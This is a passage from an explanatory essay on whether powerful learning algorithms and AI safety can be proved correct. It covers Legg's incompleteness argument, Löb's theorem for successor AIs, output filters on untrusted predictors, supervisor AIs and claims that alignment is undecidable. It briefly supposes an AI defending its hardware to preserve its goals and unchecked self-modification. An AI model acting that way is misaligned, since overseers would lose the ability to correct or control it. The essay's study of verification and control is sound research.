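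3. Some of those rewards are still in the future. Replace them with the program's current estimate for the situation it is in now.
4. Rearrange the result so that the program can update its estimates after each step instead of recalculating them from scratch.

The last step produces the standard temporal difference formula, but with an expression in place of the hand-tuned learning rate. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the rate is

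**N(s′) / [N(s) × (N(s′) − γE(s′))]**.

Here N counts the visits to a situation, γ determines how much less later rewards count, and E also counts visits, but older ones count for less. If γ is 0, only the next reward matters and the rate becomes 1/N(s). The tenth reward then moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, as in an ordinary running average. In general, the ratio N(s′)/N(s) makes the program learn faster when it moves from a rarely visited situation to a familiar one, whose estimate is probably more reliable. Hutter and Legg say the intuition behind the remaining factor is unclear to them.

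They first tested the rule on a random walk along 51 positions, with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. No fixed learning rate they tried made the standard method competitive. Rates that shrank over time came much closer, but none beat the new rule. In a small grid world where wind pushes the agent off course, the new rule also did better than a standard reinforcement learner, even after they had worked hard to tune that learner. Its advantage over another standard learner was modest. In environments that change, they still had to tune one setting, which controls how quickly the program forgets old observations.

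Even this example mixes theory with selection, because Legg picked the most promising-looking derivation from a set of Hutter's unpublished, handwritten ones. The third step also replaces an unknown quantity with an estimate, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the estimates become correct. Hutter and Legg left proving this as the next task, though the standard method has such a proof under certain assumptions. The case for their rule therefore rests largely on the experiments.

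Theory has also reduced the computation needed to train large neural networks. Engineers must choose *hyperparameters* such as the learning rate before training, and trying many values on a very large network takes too much computation. They would like to find good values on a small network and reuse them on a large one, but the best learning rate usually changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer).

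Suppose a unit adds up the signals from 1,000 others, each about 1 in size and multiplied by a weight. If one training step moves every weight by 0.001 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by about 1. With 10,000 signals, the same step raises it by about 10, which may be far too much. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the rise back to about 1.

The full analysis lets the width grow without limit and scales each layer so that these changes neither vanish nor blow up. With this scaling, known as μP, the settings that work well for a narrow network, such as its learning rate, are close to those that work well for a wide one. The mathematics shows how to convert a learning rate from the small network to the large one, but someone still has to find the best rate for the small network by trial.

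### Can there be a predictive theory of deep learning?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count such transfer of hyperparameters among the early practical benefits of theory. They expect a full mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics". But they admit that people still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error", and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

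Earlier theorists proved guarantees for simple learners. Deep networks learn better than those guarantees can explain, so theorists have had to look for another kind of result. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of average behaviour instead of proofs about the worst case. They compare this with physics, where physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Their evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, the behaviour of infinitely wide networks, and patterns that recur across very different systems.

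Simon and colleagues also cite simple laws that researchers have found by measurement, such as *scaling laws*, which describe how a network's error falls as its size, data or computing power increases. These laws help researchers decide how to use a computing budget. But Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws as an open problem, so at present the laws are closer to Kepler's description of the planets' orbits than to Newton's explanation of them.

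The training data are the best reason to doubt that a simple theory could predict what a model will learn. Experimenters can inspect the rest of the process, since the basic update rule fits on one line and they can record every weight at every step. But the outcome depends on what is in the data, and Simon and colleagues concede that real data have "defied simple characterization". If a theory needs a detailed description of human language to predict what a language model will learn, it may be hardly simpler than the model.

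They reply that this complexity hides regularities, and that a theory can leave out most of the detail. Laws that hold across many architectures and datasets support this view for coarse quantities such as average error. There is much less reason to expect such regularities in a particular ability of a particular model, which may depend on details that averages leave out.

Among the teams behind the 2025 projects, Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues hope to automate much more of AI research. A theory could still follow in either case. Simon and colleagues note that engineers built steam engines before there was a science of thermodynamics, and that this science then explained far more than engines. Ricón used the same history to argue for tinkering.

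Legg's theorem does not settle this debate, because a theory can predict a network's average error on a certain kind of data without proving that the network learns every sequence in C_n.

### Why experiment came first

Legg was right that the work would be "mainly" experimental. Even the theory-based methods above needed tests, either to choose a setting or to show that they worked. But theory did supply some of the designs, so the record fits this milder claim better than his stronger one.

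The record gives little support to the idea that incompleteness is why powerful learners have been found by experiment. If it were the main obstacle, proofs should be easy to find for short algorithms and unavailable only for very complex ones. But Hutter and Legg's rule fits on one line, and they had no proof that it gives correct estimates. The basic rule for training a neural network is just as short, and theorists still cannot predict most of what it produces.

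That is also a problem for Legg's reason for his milder claim, that complex algorithms need complex theories. In deep learning, people mostly search for short training procedures, and the complexity comes from the data. The procedures are hard to analyse because of how they interact with the data, not because of their length. Legg's reasoning applies better to the trained network, which may contain gigabytes of information, but nobody designs the network's contents by hand or tries to derive them from axioms.

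No one has shown that any of these systems is in P_n for an n above the threshold. Their developers didn't need to, because they were selecting for finite goals such as solved coding tasks, game scores or low exploitability. Evidence for Legg's stronger claim would be a case where developers needed a predictor that learns every simple sequence, failed to find one by mathematics because the proof doesn't exist, and then found one by experiment. None of the systems described here came about that way.

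## Whether the safety of a powerful AI can be proved

Legg also argued that a powerful AI could not be proved safe. He made the argument in a blog post titled "Unprovability of Friendly AI", published on 15 September 2006, about five weeks before the revised version of his paper. "Friendly AI" was Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI that benefits people and doesn't destroy them. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted a design with a proof that the AI would stay friendly however long it kept changing itself.

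### Legg's sketch

Hibbard describes the post as a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Jaime Sevilla, who commented on Ricón's blog as jsevillamol, took the main argument to be roughly this:

1. Suppose F proves that a program is both powerful and safe.
2. Then F also proves that the program is powerful.
3. Gödel-style incompleteness rules out such a proof.
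4. So F cannot prove that the program is both powerful and safe.

The argument is valid if "powerful" means being in P_n for some n above m, but it would work just as well with any other property in place of "safe". It leaves open whether F can prove that the program is safe. Ricón reported in 2016 that Legg's sketch had turned out not to be solid, though he didn't explain what was wrong with it.

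### Goals and outcomes

According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to prove only that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed, not what it would achieve in the world. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, quotes a later comment in which Yudkowsky says he thought this was feasible because the proofs would cover only what happens inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. A typical theorem would be that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal, given its beliefs, and that every rewrite of its code preserves this property.

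For example, a route planner's programmers can prove that it always finds the shortest route on its map, but not that the driver will arrive.

Hibbard answered that intentions also have to exist in the physical world. Proving that an AI will keep its goals would require proving that it can maintain the hardware that stores them, which is a claim about what the AI can achieve.

Hibbard is right that a proof about code is not also a proof about the machine that runs it. But the proof can assume that the chip executes its instructions correctly, and engineers can measure how often chips fail to. This is a much smaller assumption than a forecast of what an AI will do to the economy. Hibbard's objection is stronger over the indefinite future that Yudkowsky had in mind, because hardware wears out and people may attack it. To keep its goals for a thousand years, an AI has to defend or replace its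 hardware, and no proof about its code shows that it will succeed.

Goertzel called an AI with provably stable goals "internally" Friendly and one with provably good effects "physically" Friendly, and he worried most about the gap between the two. In his extreme example, aliens destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000, so an AI with perfect goals would still bring disaster. A proof can exclude such cases by stating an assumption, but the assumption may be false. Goertzel pointed out that someone in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the physics of the time.

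### A proof that an AI can trust its successor

Even the internal proof faces a logical obstacle, though not the one in Legg's theorem. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The obvious argument for the successor's safety is that it will do only what F proves safe, and that whatever F proves is true.

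F cannot prove the second half. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F proves "if F proves A, then A" only when F already proves A. So if F proved this conditional for the statement "switching off the cooling is safe", it would also prove that switching off the cooling is safe.

One way round this is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. The first AI uses F with a million reflection principles added one on top of another, the second uses all but the last of them, and so on. Each AI can then prove that its successor's theorems are true, but the extra axioms run out after a million generations. Alternatively, the AI could choose successors whose behaviour it can check directly, without a general argument about everything they might prove. This works for simple changes, but it is much harder to see how it would work for a successor far more intelligent than its designer.

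### A powerful predictor behind a filter

Some safety properties are easy to prove even when the system contains a predictor too complex to analyse. Suppose a controller in a chemical plant uses a predictor p to choose a valve setting between 0 and 100. Its designers want the setting never to go above 80, so they add a filter that replaces any higher setting with 80.

F can prove that the controller never outputs more than 80. If the chosen setting is at most 80, the controller outputs it unchanged, and if it is higher, the controller outputs 80. The proof doesn't depend on p's code, so a single theorem covers every program p, including members of P_n for n = 1,000,000. F cannot prove that any of those programs is in P_n, but Legg's argument does not apply to the limit of 80, because a program doesn't have to be complex to stay within it. For example, a very short program that always outputs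 0 does so.

A commenter on the 2008 post *Nonsentient Optimizers* argued that an AI isn't intelligent if you can prove it won't turn the universe into paperclips. He thought that an intelligent being's output has restrictions, but that they are too complicated to prove. The filter is a counterexample, because its proof holds however intelligent p is. It also limits Legg's broad statement that incompleteness restricts the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general". The commenter's argument is stronger for paperclips, because no simple test of an output can show whether it is a step towards that outcome.

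The proof about the valve covers only the number the program outputs, and the valve itself may stick. A setting of 80 may be too high on a hot day. The controller might also do damage with permitted settings, for example by switching between 0 and 80 every second. The proof also doesn't show that the controller will output a setting at all.

That last omission is surprisingly hard to repair. Members of P_n always answer, by definition, but for large n a sound F cannot prove this of any of them. The argument is not in Legg's paper, although it relies on his lower bound:

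1. Suppose F proves that p always answers, and p is in P_n.
2. Build a master predictor that searches for proofs in F that particular programs always answer. At each step, it considers the programs it has found so far and adds each one's past errors to its position in the list. It then copies the guess of the program with the lowest total. Until it finds one, it guesses 0.
3. All these programs really do always answer, because F is sound. So the master predictor always answers too.
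4. On any sequence in C_n, p makes finitely many errors, so its total stops rising. Once the search has found p, only finitely many programs can ever have a total as low as p's, and each can cause only finitely many errors before its own total is too high. The master predictor therefore learns the sequence, which puts it in P_n.
5. But the master predictor consists only of F and some fixed code. For large n it is too short to be in P_n, which is a contradiction.

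The designers could add a timer, so that the controller uses 0 whenever p takes more than a million steps. F can prove that this timed version of p always answers. By the argument above, the timed version is not in P_n for large n, even if p is. At that level of power, designers cannot have both the predictor's full ability and a proof in F that it will always answer. A real plant could not use the late predictions anyway, because its controller has to respond in time.

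### When doing nothing is dangerous

When safety requires prediction, it can be as hard to prove as power. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at every step. A hidden sequence in C_n determines which button causes an accident at that step, and the agent finds out after each press. This is the earlier guessing game with accidents in place of missed rewards, so for n above m, F cannot prove that any particular agent eventually avoids accidents on every sequence in C_n.

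If there is also a third button that does nothing, an agent that always presses it never causes an accident, and the proof takes one line. Legg's argument requires every simple program to be unsafe, so it does not apply when an agent can safely do nothing. A factory robot can usually stop safely, while an autopilot in mid-air cannot, but the autopilot does not need to predict every sequence in C_n.

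### Conditional proofs

Even the game with two buttons allows a conditional proof of the kind Sevilla suggested, which takes the system's power as given. For every program p, F proves that if p is in P_n, an agent that uses p to choose its buttons causes only finitely many accidents. F doesn't have to prove that p is in P_n, but someone who relies on the theorem needs some other reason to believe that it is. The number of accidents, though finite, could still be in the billions.

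Sevilla gave an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of safe AI. Researchers there worked on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. They proved that one idealised agent, powerful enough to solve the halting problem, cooperates with a copy of itself when each can read the other's code. Later work extended the approach to agents that a computer could run. Sevilla suggested that if researchers could make such idealised agents friendly, they could almost certainly do the same for real ones, with some caveats.

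A weaker agent isn't necessarily safe just because a stronger one is. In the two-button game, an agent that can solve the halting problem can find out whether a program will ever print its next bit, so it never gets stuck waiting. It can follow the first program that fits the data, and on every computable sequence it will eventually stop causing accidents. A real agent using the same method would have to guess when to stop waiting, and on some sequences it would keep causing accidents forever. Ricón replied that there was also a big gap between simple agents in a prisoner's dilemma and a complete general intelligence.

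Sevilla also doubted that safety needs a proof. He wrote that nobody has proved his laptop won't burst into flames, yet he was confident enough to use it, and that similar confidence in an AI's safety would be impressive.

### Proofs about trained networks

A trained neural network is a fixed, finite calculation, so the main obstacle to proving a precise limit on its output is the amount of work. A network trained to pick the larger of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs, and running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A network that takes ten 16-bit numbers has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible inputs, far too many to try.

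A proof can cover many inputs at once by tracking ranges instead of single values. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x − y if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for y − x. The network then adds the two outputs. Each output must lie between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2.

The bound is correct but loose. The two units are never positive at the same time, so the total is at most 1. One can prove this by treating x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases. With 1,000 hidden units that can each be on or off, there may be up to 2^1000 combinations, so a practical proof needs insight into how the units work together.

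All of this requires a precise formula for the property, though it doesn't require showing that the network is in P_n. There is no agreed formula for "harmful" that applies to text or images.

### Claims that alignment is undecidable

Some recent papers argue that no method can verify whether an AI is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives several arguments for this, two of them about a system that doesn't change:

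- By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given safety property.
- By a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure can describe a complete run of a computer, so such a list would reveal which programs never halt. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can verify safety across all possible finite machines.

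The second is a reply to Melo and colleagues, who in his account argued in 2025 that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt would resolve the undecidability. He accepts that this works for any one fixed machine, though the check may take an impractical amount of computation. He objects that an AI that changes itself may end up in any of infinitely many configurations.

Both arguments concern a method that must give the right answer for every program or every statement. They don't rule out a proof about one chosen design, or even a theorem about infinitely many designs. The theorem about the valve, for example, covers every predictor p on every machine that runs the filter correctly. By contrast, choosing the design carefully doesn't avoid the limit set by Legg's theorem.

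Gumbau Mezquita then represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next. He shows that for many such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its safety. This is another application of Rice's theorem, here to the property of staying safe. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing.

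That doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it answers every input 0, 1, 2, … with a number no greater than 80, and consider this rule:

- If the program's answer to input 0 is 2, the next program answers 100 to everything.
- Otherwise, the next program gives the same answer to input 0, and it answers every later input as the old program answered the one before.

The rule meets the conditions of his theorem because it turns the safe program that always answers 2 into an unsafe one. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves safety. But if the first program answers 1 to input 0 and 0 to everything else, the next answers 1 to the first two inputs, the one after that to the first three, and so on. Although the behaviour changes at every step, a short induction proves that every program in the series is safe.

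Gumbau Mezquita could reply that this system isn't general, because he reserves the word for systems whose self-modification is unrestricted. His conclusion is then close to true by definition, and developers who want a proof can restrict the modifications. One method he lists is *proof-carrying code*, in which each change must come with a proof of its own safety. A given proof can be checked mechanically, so the only harm from undecidability is that safe changes without a proof are rejected. He regards such restrictions as sacrifices, but his theorems don't establish how much ability a system would lose, which is a practical question.

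He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to verify a general AI would itself have to be general and would need its own supervisor. This argument applies to a supervisor that must judge everything the first AI might do. The valve filter's task is easier because it enforces only one limit, which requires no understanding of the predictor.

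Goertzel had earlier suggested designing an AI to keep itself easy to analyse. His "Simple Optimization Machine" has the objectives of achieving its goal within certain constraints and keeping it simple to estimate how well it will do so. Designers could require that an educated person be able to follow the estimate. He wanted statistical predictions about such a system rather than certainty. Its behaviour would depend heavily on how the designers weighed the two objectives, since an AI whose only objective was to be easy to predict might do nothing.

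### Waiting for a proof

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that he should not build an AI until he knew positively that it was safe. Legg's main objection by then was that solving the problem of friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He also commented that someone working without a concrete design would miss important things. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, because provably safe designs "aren't going to matter much to us if we're already dead".

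Yudkowsky replied that an AI's safety is not a separate module, and that a problem doesn't get easier because there is little time to solve it. Another commenter argued that a plan must include some understanding of why it would work, even if its chance of success is only one per cent, and that hoping for the best doesn't count. In Yudkowsky's view, a filter like the one on the valve would not make an AI friendly, even with a sound proof, because the predictor behind it would still have whatever goals it had before.
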